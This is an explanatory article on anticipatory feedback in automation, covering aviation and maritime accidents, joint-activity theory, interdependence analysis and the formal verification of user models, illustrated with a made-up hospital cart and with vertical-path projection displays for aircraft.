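# Anticipatory feedback: how automation shows people what it has done and what it will do next

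## What anticipatory feedback is and why automation needs it

Anticipatory feedback is information from an automated system that helps a person predict what the system will do next. Some of it is history information, a record of what the system has done and what has changed. The rest is projection, a display or statement of the actions or states to expect, given stated assumptions. A car's navigation screen can show both. The trail behind the car is history information, and the route ahead and arrival time are a projection that holds only if the driver follows the route and the traffic stays as it is. Every projection has a horizon, which is how far ahead it reaches. A useful horizon might be two seconds for a robot arm and several hours for a ship.

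Anticipatory feedback is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and much of the early evidence comes from aviation. In the 1980s airlines introduced "glass cockpits", where computer screens replaced many of the dials and flight computers took over much of the routine flying. The researcher Earl Wiener watched crews use them on working flights and kept hearing the same questions about the automation. *Patterns in How People Think and Work*, a white paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, lists three: what is it doing now, why did it do that, and what will it do next?

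Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who followed up Wiener's observations, took these questions as signs of automation surprise, in which automation does something its operator did not expect. The surprise usually has a long lead-up, which often starts when a pilot selects the wrong mode or the system changes mode by itself. A mode is a setting that determines how the automation responds to the same input or event, so from then on the crew expects one thing while the aircraft is on course to do another. According to EUROCONTROL, crews generally discover this not from their displays but when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

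Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, names two main causes of automation surprise and argues that they need different remedies. One is that operators have too little information about the state of the automation. Anticipatory feedback can supply this information directly. The other is that operators have a poor user model, or simplified picture of how the machine behaves. Better feedback helps here too, but more slowly, because people have to see many predictions come true or fail before they correct their model.

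### Norman's argument about silent compensation

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), which the Royal Society published the following year, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that poor feedback was the real problem behind the accidents in aviation and industry that many people blamed on "overautomation". The automation of the time could take over work that people used to do, but it could not handle every abnormality, and it gave the crew little information about what it was doing. This causes no harm in normal conditions. When conditions exceed what the equipment can handle, however, the crew has to deal with the problem without knowing how it developed.

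Norman's clearest example is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The imbalance would have swung the nose to the right, but the autopilot kept correcting for it until it reached its limit. The crew then had no time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and the dive severely damaged it.

A fuel leak that a captain reported to NASA in 1987 began in much the same way and ended better. Shortly after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer mentioned that the level in tank 3 was falling even though all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent the second officer to look at the wing from a cabin window, and then noticed that the control wheel was cocked to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was streaming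 off the wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds. The second officer saved time by mentioning the odd reading before knowing what was wrong.

Norman's remaining case involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod, and the captain died. The first officer had made nearly all the required calls and got no reply. The silence did not stand out because the captain rarely replied to anything, and was also the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. But the captain was incapacitated, and may already have died of a heart attack. United Airlines had earlier run a simulator study in which captains feigned a subtle incapacitation during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise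 the problem.

Norman ties the cases together with two thought experiments. In one, an aircraft captain hands control to the autopilot; in the other, to the first officer. From the captain's seat, both tasks now run automatically. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", while the autopilot would make the same corrections without alerting the captain.

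The narrow claim, that information can be present in the cockpit without helping anyone, seems right. The autopilots in the engine and fuel cases moved the same wheel that the pilots use, so anyone could have seen the correction building up. Norman took part in an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the second officer missed the wheel position again, despite having read the accident report. The broader claim, that a human in the autopilot's place would have spoken up in time, is a prediction. The Cape Cod crash and the United study are evidence that people, too, sometimes fail to speak or act. Norman planned a formal experiment on the thought experiments but had not yet run it.

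Some made-up numbers for the engine case show what the missing remark would contain. The autopilot is using 60 percent of its available correction, and that figure has risen by two percentage points a minute since the engine began to fail. The rise is history information. The projection is that the autopilot will reach its limit in 20 minutes if the rise continues at the same rate. If the engine then fails outright, that assumption no longer holds and the 20-minute estimate is useless, so the crew needs to see the assumption along with the number.

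Norman grants that this is not hard to program for one known fault. It is harder to handle the next fault, which will occur in a different system and which nobody wrote a monitor for. Norman also says one reason designers leave the feedback out is that the automation works without it. A designer whose task is to build a device that controls a function can complete that task without adding feedback.

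### What partners need from each other

Norman credits the informal chatter of a good crew with keeping everyone up to date, but does not analyse it in much detail. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) analyse it more closely in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, starting from the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation. They call an extended set of actions a joint activity when the people involved intend to work together and what each one does depends on what the others do. A duet meets this definition because each musician responds to the other, which they would not do if they played the same piece in separate rooms.

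Joint activity rests on a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to do the work that coordination takes. In one example of a convoy, Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way, so he follows Alice. If Alice has agreed to this, she will drive more slowly and avoid the shorter but more complicated route. If Bob isn't sure that she agreed, a few turns down side streets may make him think she is lost, and he may give up. The compact also requires anyone who wants to leave the activity to tell the others.

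Within the compact, partners have to meet three requirements:

- **Mutual predictability.** Each partner can predict the others' actions reasonably well, including how long they will take, and makes their own actions predictable in return.
- **Directability.** Each partner can deliberately change what the others are doing as conditions and priorities change. For automation, directability is how easily a person can change what it is doing or will do.
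- **Common ground.** This is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and rely on when they coordinate.

Common ground includes what the partners knew beforehand, what has happened since they started, and the current state of the work. Anticipatory feedback includes past events because they are part of this common ground. Someone who joins an operation halfway through has to catch up on what has happened before the present makes sense, and a pilot who suddenly has to take over from an autopilot is in much the same position.

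An autopilot can't agree to the compact, so its designer has to build in what a human partner would provide under it. The first requirement is predictability, which is harder to achieve as machines improve. People readily hand tasks to a simple mechanism because they can tell what it will do. A system that adapts to its operator's habits may fit them better but be harder to predict, which gives the operator a reason not to adapt in return.

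The designer also has to make it obvious what the system's targets and limits are, what has just changed, and what the system is about to do. People can often work out what a colleague hasn't told them by asking themselves what they would do in the same position. This works poorly with a flight computer, which may determine its next action in a way no pilot would.

Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that the more intelligent a system is, the more it needs collaborative skills. Equipment that never failed and could handle every situation, an extreme Norman had described, would need no operator and therefore no feedback for one. Short of that extreme, a more capable system takes over more of the work, so the person who must step in has more to catch up on. The same issue now applies to AI agents, software that carries out tasks with some independence. In a seminar presentation, Woods (2025) asked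 how to design them as collaborative players in a joint activity when disruptions arise.

### What a display has to make visible

Engineers have traditionally divided work between people and machines with lists of what each does better. Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that this method cannot solve coordination problems, because automation changes the human's job instead of just removing part of it. They want designers to ask "How do we make them get along together?"

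The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows what happens when nobody has answered that question. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstruct it from the crew's point of view. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. Within an hour the cable to its GPS antenna came apart, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from a starting point, the compass heading and the measured speed, but did not account for drift from wind and current.

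The receiver did signal the change. During the busy period around departure, it gave one beep that lasted less than a second and sounded much like a digital watch. After that, it showed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen behind a curtain at the back of the bridge, in letters about one-sixth the size of the position digits, which looked the same as before.

The backup failed as well. The autopilot kept its own estimate of the ship's position and would have sounded an alarm if that estimate had differed too much from the GPS position. But it regularly refreshed the estimate with GPS data, and the receiver labeled its estimated positions the same way as real ones. The two positions therefore agreed even though both were wrong. About 34 hours after departure, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from its planned course. None of the more than 1,000 passengers were injured.

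The officers had looked at the GPS display many times to read off a position, and they found one. This shows the difference between available information and observability, which is how well a person can see what the automation is doing and will do, relative to the state of the task. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest a demanding test of observability, which is whether an indication helps people see what they did not expect to see.

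They propose that displays of automation should have three properties:

1. **Event-based.** The display highlights changes and events, where most displays show only the current state. On the *Royal Majesty* this could have been a conspicuous mark at the moment the satellite signal disappeared.
2. **Future-oriented.** Besides historical information, the display helps operators anticipate changes and know what to expect and where to look next.
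3. **Pattern-based.** Operators can spot an abnormality at a glance, without calculating or combining scattered figures. A second radio-navigation receiver stood near the GPS, and several officers said they had checked it, but comparing two sets of coordinates in one's head is hard work. As two points on a chart, the same figures would have shown an obvious gap.

EUROCONTROL describes a nuclear plant display that illustrates the pattern-based idea. The display, developed after the Three Mile Island accident, plots key reactor measurements around a centre so that a healthy plant forms a regular octagon. Different kinds of failure bend the octagon into different shapes, which operators learn to recognise.

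Lützhöft and Dekker propose the three properties on the basis of accidents and earlier research, but do not test them. They point out that the ship's integrated display showed the planned track but no projected one, which made drift hard to anticipate. However, a projection that started from the false GPS position would have shown the ship sailing towards Boston, and might have reassured the officers further. To be useful, the projection would have needed to show its main assumption, for instance as a band of possible positions that widened with every hour since the last satellite fix.

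Seeing what a machine will do next is also of limited value to someone who can't change it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, therefore pair observability with directability, and want designers to build in both from the beginning. Users have to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and be able to redirect it smoothly when they recognise a need to intervene. Lützhöft and Dekker describe directability as something like delegating to a crew member, where the operator hands over part of a problem and keeps control of the strategy. Step-by-step supervision would waste both the person and the machine. Because users need to be able to intervene, a projection has to reach far enough ahead for them to notice it, decide and act.

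### Why more feedback is not always better

Showing people more also adds work, because signalling, monitoring and staying predictable all take time and effort. Klein and colleagues call these coordination costs, and partners are supposed to keep them low for one another. Common ground makes this possible. A relay runner about to pass the baton shouts "stick", and the next runner knows to reach back for it. Strangers would need a couple of sentences to convey the same message, which would take too long in a race.

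The timing of a message matters as well as its length. Air traffic controllers sometimes radio a question to pilots in the middle of a checklist, and the pilots then skip a critical step. Such interruptions have contributed to several accidents. A considerate partner judges whether the other person can take an interruption and directs their attention to the few things that matter most at that moment. This is hard to automate because it depends on knowing what the other person is doing and what they already know.

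The duty to reveal intentions conflicts with the duty to limit demands on the crew. A flight computer that displayed every target, limit and upcoming action would fully reveal its intentions, but the crew would have to read, check and perhaps respond to all of it. If designers remove items until the display is comfortable to use, they will eventually remove one that would have prevented a surprise. The same conflict affects transparency, meaning how far an interface reveals the automation's plans, reasoning and expected outcomes.

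The usual compromise is an alarm that sounds when some value crosses a fixed threshold, but it tends to sound either too often or too late. In the engine case, an alarm set at a small fraction of the autopilot's range might sound in ordinary turbulence, and crews would learn to ignore it, while one set close to the limit might leave them a few seconds to act. Norman considered the spread of such alarms a good example of how *not* to inform people. He wanted continual, unobtrusive feedback instead, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide it. Attempts at the time either gave too little information or were as intrusive as a "back-seat driver".

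Some feedback may be less demanding because it needs no separate message. Robotics researchers use "legibility" to mean how early an observer can infer a robot's goal from its movement. If a robot's arm swings wide towards the cup on the left, someone across the table may know where it is going without reading anything.

A serious rival view favors what designers call management by exception, in which automation stays quiet until it needs a person. Attention is scarce and most operations are routine, so a message that changes nobody's actions takes attention without any benefit, and a steady stream of such messages may teach people to stop looking. This approach depends on the equipment detecting early enough that it needs a person. The 747's autopilot gave the crew no useful warning before it could correct no further, and the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot never detected a problem with its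 position. The quiet design looks much stronger where detection is reliable and people have time to respond.

Researchers who want to settle such disputes for a particular system need to measure both how feedback helps people and how it burdens them. The standard concept for measuring the benefits is situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. These levels correspond loosely to the three questions that pilots ask. A person can succeed at one level and fail at the next. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* read the digits on the GPS screen correctly but did not understand that these were estimates, and so projected a safe arrival in Boston.

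The main concept for describing the drawbacks of anticipatory feedback is workload, the mental effort a task demands. Experimenters often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, participants rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, then their own performance, effort and frustration. The experimenter combines the six ratings into one score, either by averaging them or by weighting them according to which factors mattered most to the participant. The score measures how demanding the task felt, which can differ from how well the person did it. A display can improve someone's projections while raising their workload, which may be acceptable on a quiet ocean crossing but not on final approach.

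## Working out what a person must be able to anticipate

Designers who want to inform people without giving them too much information have to decide what those people need to predict. They can first list the points where the person's work depends on the machine's, then check whether the interface gives the person enough information to keep track of the machine at those points. The first step takes judgement and knowledge of the job. A computer can do much of the second, which is mostly mathematics.

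The example for both steps is a made-up hospital cart that drives itself from the pharmacy to the wards, where nurses open it and take out medicines.

### Listing the dependencies

Engineers often describe automation by its level, on a ten-point scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed in 1978 while studying underwater robots. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts on its own and ignores the person. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) argues that designers learn little from a level about what the person and the computer need from each other. At level 6, for instance, the computer selects an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it", but Sheridan and Verplank's table of what each party does at this level has no entry for stopping the computer.

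The 2011 article suggests writing down, for each step of the work, what each party depends on the other for. A person who has to approve an action needs to know the action, the reasoning behind it and the computer's confidence level. The computer needs the approval and any constraints on what it may do. To report back afterwards, it also needs information about what to report, when, how and to whom.

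In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed this idea into a fuller method called interdependence analysis. Analysts break the job into tasks and list what each task requires, such as knowledge, skills, battery power or time. They then rate the performer of each task as able to do it reliably, able to do it but not reliably, able to supply only part of what it requires, or unable to do it. They rate each of the other team members as unable to help, able to make the work more efficient, able to make it more reliable, or able to supply something the performer can't do without.

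Some of the resulting dependencies are "hard", meaning the job can't go ahead without help. Others are "soft", meaning the performer could manage alone but does better with help, such as a colleague's remark that it has started to rain. Soft dependencies matter a great deal for anticipatory feedback. The autopilot of Norman's 747 needed nothing from the crew until it was close to its limit, so designers who analyzed only hard dependencies would have had no reason to make it report the growing correction.

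For each dependency they decide to support, the designers ask what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. Predictability here is mutual, as Klein and colleagues described it.

*Coactive Design* gives the example of a robot that the researcher Fong described in 2001. It could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive over or through one. A person could often tell from a picture. To help, the person had to be able to see the obstacle, their answer had to change what the robot did, and the robot had to ask predictably before going on. Fong met these requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot made the decision itself, so the person also had to be able to anticipate how long it would wait and what it would do after that.

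A short table for the hospital cart might look like this:

| Part of the job | How well the cart does it alone | What the nurse must be able to see | What the nurse must be able to predict | What the nurse must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the ward | Reliably | Where the cart is | When it will arrive | The destination |
| Judge whether it can get past an obstacle | Not always correctly | A picture of the obstacle | When the cart will ask for help, and what it will do if nobody answers | The decision, by answering yes or no |
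| Hand over the medicines | Not at all, because it has no arms | Whether it has parked or is only waiting | Whether it could move while someone is reaching in | Whether it moves, with a Stop button |

The arrival time is a soft dependency. The cart can reach the ward whether or not anyone expects it, but a nurse who knows when it will arrive can finish another task first. A full table would also cover what the cart needs from the nurse, such as confirmation that the door is shut.

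Supporting one dependency often creates another. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a guide dog, which helps a blind person get around but needs that person to direct it. If the cart signals for help with obstacles, someone has to notice the signal, and the hospital has to decide who. Analysts therefore go back over the table after each design decision.

The team at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which included several of the method's developers, used it in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Operators guided a simulated humanoid robot through disaster-relief tasks over a network that delayed every signal by at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The team's table showed that the robot could not verify its own grasp and didn't always position its hand correctly.

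The team nevertheless tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. The operator had no chance to check the grasp, and the replay failed repeatedly. The next version played one step at a time and showed the operator each action before it happened, but an operator who saw a mistake coming could only abort and script the whole sequence again. In the version that worked, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. This let the operator both predict and redirect the robot, as Christoffersen and Woods had recommended.

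The operator could also see a virtual arm that showed where the real arm would go, green if the robot could reach that position and red if it couldn't. Operators used the virtual arm for 99 percent of arm commands in the hose task. For the other 1 percent they controlled the joints directly, and Johnson and colleagues report that three of the five runs would have failed without that option. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control might well have removed direct joint control.

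The team came first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the teams also differed in skill and software and none of them competed both with and without the analysis. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. The more modest benefit is that every item on the display has a written reason for being there, and designers can question an item that doesn't support any row of the table. Johnson and colleagues want only enough observability, predictability and directability to support the chosen dependencies, but their method doesn't estimate how much effort each item takes to read.

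### Checking the interface against the machine

According to the last row of the cart's table, a nurse must be able to predict whether the cart could move while someone is reaching in. A designer may believe the interface makes this clear but have overlooked an unusual sequence of events. Degani and Heymann's *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* presents a way to search all the sequences.

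Researchers describe the equipment as a state machine, which is a list of states and the events that move the equipment from one state to another. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu give the example of a light with two switches in their 2013 review of this kind of work, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. Flipping either switch is an event, and the light is on whenever exactly one switch is up.

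Degani and Heymann's method needs four things:

- a state machine for the equipment's real behaviour
- a second state machine for the user model
- a task specification, which sorts the equipment's states into classes that the user must tell apart, such as legal and illegal
- a description of the interface, which determines what the user can see of each event

The user can observe some events directly. The interface "masks" others, so that different events look the same, and doesn't show the rest at all.

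The analyst then runs the two state machines in step, tracking a pair (q, p), where q is the equipment's actual state and p is the state the user believes it is in. Suppose an event α takes the equipment from q to q′. If the user observes α, the user model should have a transition for α from p to some state p′, and the pair becomes (q′, p′). If the interface masks α, the user model takes its transition for the masked version, written Π(α), and the pair again becomes (q′, p′). If the user sees nothing, only the equipment changes state, and the pair becomes (q′, p).

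The analyst starts from a matching pair and follows every possible event until no new pairs appear, looking for two kinds of fault. In an error state, the user believes the equipment is in a legal state when it isn't, or the reverse. In a blocking state, the equipment can do something for which the user model has no transition, so the user doesn't know it can happen.

Degani and Heymann illustrate this with an abstract machine that has five numbered states and five events, one of them unobserved. The user model has only three states, A, B and C. Running the two together gives eleven pairs, which include an error state and a state that blocks one of the events. The hospital cart can also have five states, and its faults are easier to picture:

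| State | Safe to reach in? | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | Yes | Someone presses Start → Driving |
| Driving | No | A person comes near → Creeping (no signal); an obstacle appears → Waiting (the cart visibly halts); someone presses Stop → Parked |
| Creeping | No | The person leaves → Driving (no signal); an obstacle appears → Waiting (the cart visibly halts); someone presses Stop → Parked |
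| Waiting | No | The path clears → Driving (the cart visibly moves off); someone presses Stop → Parked; one minute passes → Locked (no signal) |
| Locked | Yes | Someone presses Reset → Parked |

A button has no effect in any state where the table doesn't mention it.

Suppose a nurse's user model of the cart has two states, Moving and Stopped. Pressing Start makes the cart move, and the Stop button or an obstacle makes it stop. In this model, a stopped cart stays still until someone presses Start, so it is safe to reach in.

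The nurse presses Start, and the pair is (Driving, Moving). If someone walks past, it becomes (Creeping, Moving). The nurse hasn't noticed the change, but this does no harm because both states are unsafe. Then a trolley blocks the corridor and the cart halts. The pair is now (Waiting, Stopped), which is an error state because the nurse wrongly thinks it is safe to reach in. It is also a blocking state, because when someone wheels the trolley away, the cart will move off without anyone pressing Start, which can't happen according to the nurse's model.

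If the trolley stays for over a minute, the cart locks and the pair becomes (Locked, Stopped). The nurse is now right, by chance, that the cart is safe. But if the nurse presses Start, the pair becomes (Locked, Moving), because the nurse expects the cart to drive off and it doesn't. This is also an error state, and the check counts it the same as the earlier one, even though it is much less serious because it wastes a minute, while the earlier error could injure a hand.

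The hospital might try to fix this by teaching the nurses that a cart that halts by itself is Waiting and may set off again. This removes the dangerous error, but after a minute the pair becomes (Locked, Waiting), and the nurses stand back from a cart that is safe to open. Instructions alone can't solve this, because the nurses can't tell a waiting cart from a locked one without timing it. The cart needs a signal, such as a light that comes on when it locks. With the light and a user model that includes Locked, the analyst finds five pairs, all matching, and no blocked events.

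The check therefore helps separate the two causes of automation surprise that Mauro named. If some user model passes with the existing interface, better training could be enough. If none does, designers have to change what the interface shows or how the machine behaves.

### A mismatch in an autopilot

Degani and Heymann applied the method to the part of an aircraft's autopilot that controls climbs and descents. They worked out its real behaviour through extensive testing in a flight simulator and took the user model from the aircraft manual. That part was small enough to analyse by hand.

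In vertical speed mode, the autopilot climbs or descends at a set rate. In the constrained version of this mode, it switches to capture mode as the aircraft nears a target altitude, and capture mode levels the aircraft off there. In the unconstrained version, it keeps climbing or descending. If the crew sets a new target during capture, the autopilot returns to vertical speed mode. It uses the constrained version if the new target is ahead of the altitude where capture *began*, and the unconstrained version if it is behind. In the user model, the version depends instead on whether the new target is ahead of or behind the aircraft's *current* altitude.

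The two rules usually give the same result. But suppose an aircraft climbing to 27,000 feet begins its capture at 26,000 feet. As it passes 26,500 feet, the crew sets a new target of 26,200 feet, which is below the aircraft but above the altitude where capture began. The autopilot enters the constrained version, but a crew following the user model expects the unconstrained one. To predict the mode correctly, the crew would have to know the altitude at which capture began.

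A report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System shows why this part of the autopilot deserved attention. A crew climbing to 27,000 feet was passing 26,500 when air traffic control told them to descend to 24,000. When the first officer selected the new altitude, the autopilot had already entered capture mode. It abandoned the capture and kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. There was no warning, and neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. At that rate, the climb had continued for more than six minutes.

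The difference between the two rules can't explain this incident alone. The new target of 24,000 feet was presumably below both the aircraft and the altitude where capture began, so both rules predict an unconstrained climb. The crew probably had a simpler model than the manual's: selecting a lower altitude makes the aircraft descend. If the analysts had checked this simpler model, they would have found the error state at once. The result of a check depends heavily on whose model the analyst uses, and a manual describes what a well-trained user should believe.

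### Finding the smallest interface that works

Heymann and Degani later published an algorithm that works in the opposite direction. It generates the simplest correct user model and interface from the machine and the task specification, by merging any states that the user never needs to tell apart.

The algorithm marks the pairs of machine states that have to stay separate. It starts with pairs whose states belong to different classes in the task specification. For each remaining pair, it checks whether the same event could lead from those two states to a pair it has already marked. If so, it marks that pair as well, since a user who confused the two states now would make a wrong prediction later. When it finds no more pairs to mark, it covers the machine's states with as few groups as it can. No group may contain a marked pair, and each event must lead from one group into a single other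 group or back into the same one.

The cart's five states make ten pairs. Six of these combine a safe state with an unsafe one, so the states in each of those pairs must stay separate. Parked and Locked are both safe, but pressing Start makes a parked cart drive off and does nothing to a locked one, so the algorithm separates them too. It does not separate Driving, Creeping and Waiting, because in all three the cart may move without warning and the Stop button parks it. The smallest correct user model therefore has three states, which the hospital could call "parked", "may move" and "locked". That is one fewer than the repaired model, which kept Moving and Waiting separate.

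This gives a lower limit on what the designers must show. With only two labels, at least two states that need to stay separate would share a label, and the nurse's prediction would be wrong after at least one sequence of events. The limit is useful in arguments about clutter. A designer can remove the distinction between driving and creeping without making the nurse's predictions about safety worse, but removing the lock light would bring back an error.

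The limit applies only to what information is shown, and doesn't determine whether the light should be red, how bright it should be or how far ahead a warning should come. A design that just meets the limit isn't necessarily the best one. Most people think of driving and waiting as very different, so they may find a single label for both hard to learn. They may also want to know *why* the cart has halted, even if the answer doesn't affect whether to reach in.

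The smallest interface also works only for someone who has seen every event. A nurse who has followed the cart from the start needs only one signal from it, the lock light, because the nurse makes the other changes between the three groups by pressing buttons. A nurse who arrives to find the cart standing still can't tell without a label whether it has parked or is waiting. The cart should therefore display its current group continuously. Even then, the new arrival won't know how long it has been there or what it was trying to do.

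### Where the method stops working

The same problem affects the check, which assumes that users see every observable event, remember the user model and apply it correctly. It also relies on the analyst to decide which events are observable. In the case of the *Royal Majesty*, an analyst who counted the GPS receiver's beep as observed, and assumed that the officers knew what it meant, would have passed the design that put the ship aground, while one who counted it as unobserved would have found the error state immediately. Determining which analyst is right requires measuring what real users notice and predict.

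The designers also have to know the task in advance. The three labels on the cart are enough for a nurse who wants to reach in, but may not be for a cleaner who wants to push the cart and needs to know whether the brakes are on. If the hospital gives the cart a new job, the designers have to revise the task specification and run the check again.

Size is another limit. Twenty independent on-off settings have more than a million combinations, and each added setting doubles the number, which Bolton and colleagues call the state explosion problem. Model checking, in which software searches every state a model can reach, helps because it is automatic and returns the sequence of events that leads to any fault it finds. For example, Campos and Harrison analysed the interface of a medical syringe pump with 54 states, testing whether the user could get from each state to every other. Few people would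 check all 2,862 routes by hand. Quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or temperature, are much harder for the software to handle. According to Bolton and colleagues, the techniques available in 2013 could handle no more than about half a dozen of these. They also point out that a proof applies to the model, so an analyst using an inaccurate model may find faults that the real system doesn't have or miss ones that it does.

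Learned systems cause a deeper difficulty, because Degani and Heymann assume that the machine is deterministic, so that the same event in the same state always has the same result. If the cart's maker replaces the fixed rule about obstacles with a learned model that decides whether to wait, go around or turn back, the cart may do any of the three when it meets what looks to a nurse like the same box in the same corridor. The analyst could list all three as possible, but then a user model that predicts only one outcome blocks the other two, and a user model that allows all three makes no useful prediction.

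In such a case, engineers need to know how often each outcome occurs and how much harm a wrong prediction does. They can attach a probability to each transition and calculate the chance of reaching an error state. If the cart reaches an error state on one trip in 1,000 and makes 40 trips a day, the nurses will be wrong about it about once every 25 days. That may be tolerable if they stand back from a safe cart, but not if they reach into one that is about to move. The probabilities have to come from trials and hold only for conditions like those in the trials, so the engineers need new probabilities after the maker retrains the model.

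Designers can avoid part of this problem by keeping the learned component inside a fixed set of modes. The learned model could choose the cart's route, while a few written rules determine when the cart parks, waits and locks. The designers can still check those rules exhaustively, provided that the learned model cannot override them. Nurses can then be sure whether it is safe to reach in, even though they can no longer predict which way the cart will go around a box.

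## Computing and displaying what the automation will do next

The hospital cart's state machine lists which events lead to which states, but not when those events will happen or how far the cart will have travelled by then. Software that draws a projection needs the time and the distance, so it combines the rules for changing modes with a model of how the machine moves and runs them forward together from the present.

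Vakil (1996), in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, defines an aircraft's automation mode by its targets, the controls it uses to reach them and the conditions that switch the automation to another mode. The software needs all of these, plus the stored flight plan and any armed modes, which the crew has selected but which engage only when some condition holds. A typical calculation goes like this:

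1. Read the aircraft's position, altitude, speed, flap and landing-gear settings, and the wind.
2. Read the active mode, the armed modes, their targets and the flight plan.
3. Move a simulated aircraft forward by a second or so under the rules of the active mode.
4. Check whether its new position or speed triggers a change of mode. If so, mark the spot and switch to the new mode's rules and targets.
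5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the horizon.

The software assumes throughout that the crew will do nothing more. This is rarely true for long, but it is useful because the crew want to know whether they need to act. When they change a setting, the software starts again from step 1.

Extrapolation is much simpler, as it just extends the aircraft's present motion in a straight line. Take an aircraft that is descending through 12,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute, whose crew wants it to level off at 9,000:

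| Minutes from now | Extrapolation | Projection with the level-off armed | Projection with the level-off not armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 ft | 12,000 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 1 | 10,500 ft | 10,500 ft | 10,500 ft |
| 2 | 9,000 ft | 9,000 ft | 9,000 ft |
| 3 | 7,500 ft | 9,000 ft | 7,500 ft |
| 4 | 6,000 ft | 9,000 ft | 6,000 ft |

If the crew dialled in 9,000 feet but forgot to arm the level-off, the altitude window may still read 9,000, and a pilot who checks only the window will see nothing wrong. The projection shows the path running straight through the 9,000-foot line, with no bend and no label for level flight. An extrapolated line can't reveal the mistake, because it looks the same whether or not the level-off is armed.

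A real autopilot rounds off the corner. Vakil's simulator limited this manoeuvre to 0.05 g, or about 1.6 feet per second squared. At that limit, an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) would take about 16 seconds to level off and lose about 195 feet as it did so, finishing roughly eight seconds later than in the table. That curve would hardly show on a display covering several minutes, and Vakil's software joined straight segments where the mode or target changed.

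Extrapolation can also make pilots act when they don't need to. In *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues describe a simulated arrival into New York. The flight computer had planned to descend at about 290 knots with the engines idling, then more gently while slowing to 250 knots, and to cross a waypoint called CAMRN at 11,000 feet. Controllers asked the crew to slow down early. Airliners have trouble slowing and descending at the same time, so the aircraft ended up above its planned path, and extrapolating its current motion put it too high at CAMRN. But the aircraft would soon finish slowing and descend more steeply, and a projection that accounted for this showed it rejoining the plan at the waypoint.

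Without the projection, every pilot extended the speed brakes to get back on the path. Pilots with the projection could see that they didn't need the brakes, and leaving them retracted saved 500 pounds of fuel. The team had not designed the study to measure fuel, and the figure covers one short part of one arrival.

A model predictive controller, a type of industrial controller common in oil refineries, plans a sequence of future adjustments, makes the first one, then plans the whole sequence again from new measurements. Designers can display the planned moves with little extra computing because the controller already calculates them. But only the first move is firm. If the plan is to open a valve by 2 percent now, 2 percent in a minute and 1 percent a minute later, the next calculation may replace the last two moves, so the display should draw them differently from the first.

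### The MIT side view

Vakil worked in an MIT group that wanted to help pilots follow the automation's control of altitude and speed. *Development and Evaluation of an Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, Midkiff and Hansman, 1996) describes incidents of automation surprise. Researchers in the same laboratory searched the reports that pilots filed with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System from 1990 to 1994 and found 184 such incidents, 62.7 percent of which concerned the vertical path or speed. The true share may be lower, because pilots have more reason to report a missed altitude. Controllers' radar measures altitude very precisely, and reporting an incident gives pilots some amnesty.

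There are good reasons to expect trouble in the vertical direction, however. An autopilot turns the aircraft by rolling it, but it manages altitude and speed with both pitch and thrust, and the mode determines which of the two controls altitude and which controls speed. Pilots also had less help with this harder task, because a moving map showed the planned route from above, while most information about the vertical plan came as abbreviations and numbers. *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues* (Vakil and Hansman, 2000) reports a later survey in which pilots were asked which mode changes they found difficult. Many, across several aircraft types, named the changes involved in moving to a new altitude and levelling off.

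Vakil gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew probably meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which looked almost identical on the display. The aircraft descended about twice as fast as they intended, and a side view would have shown a projected path about twice as steep.

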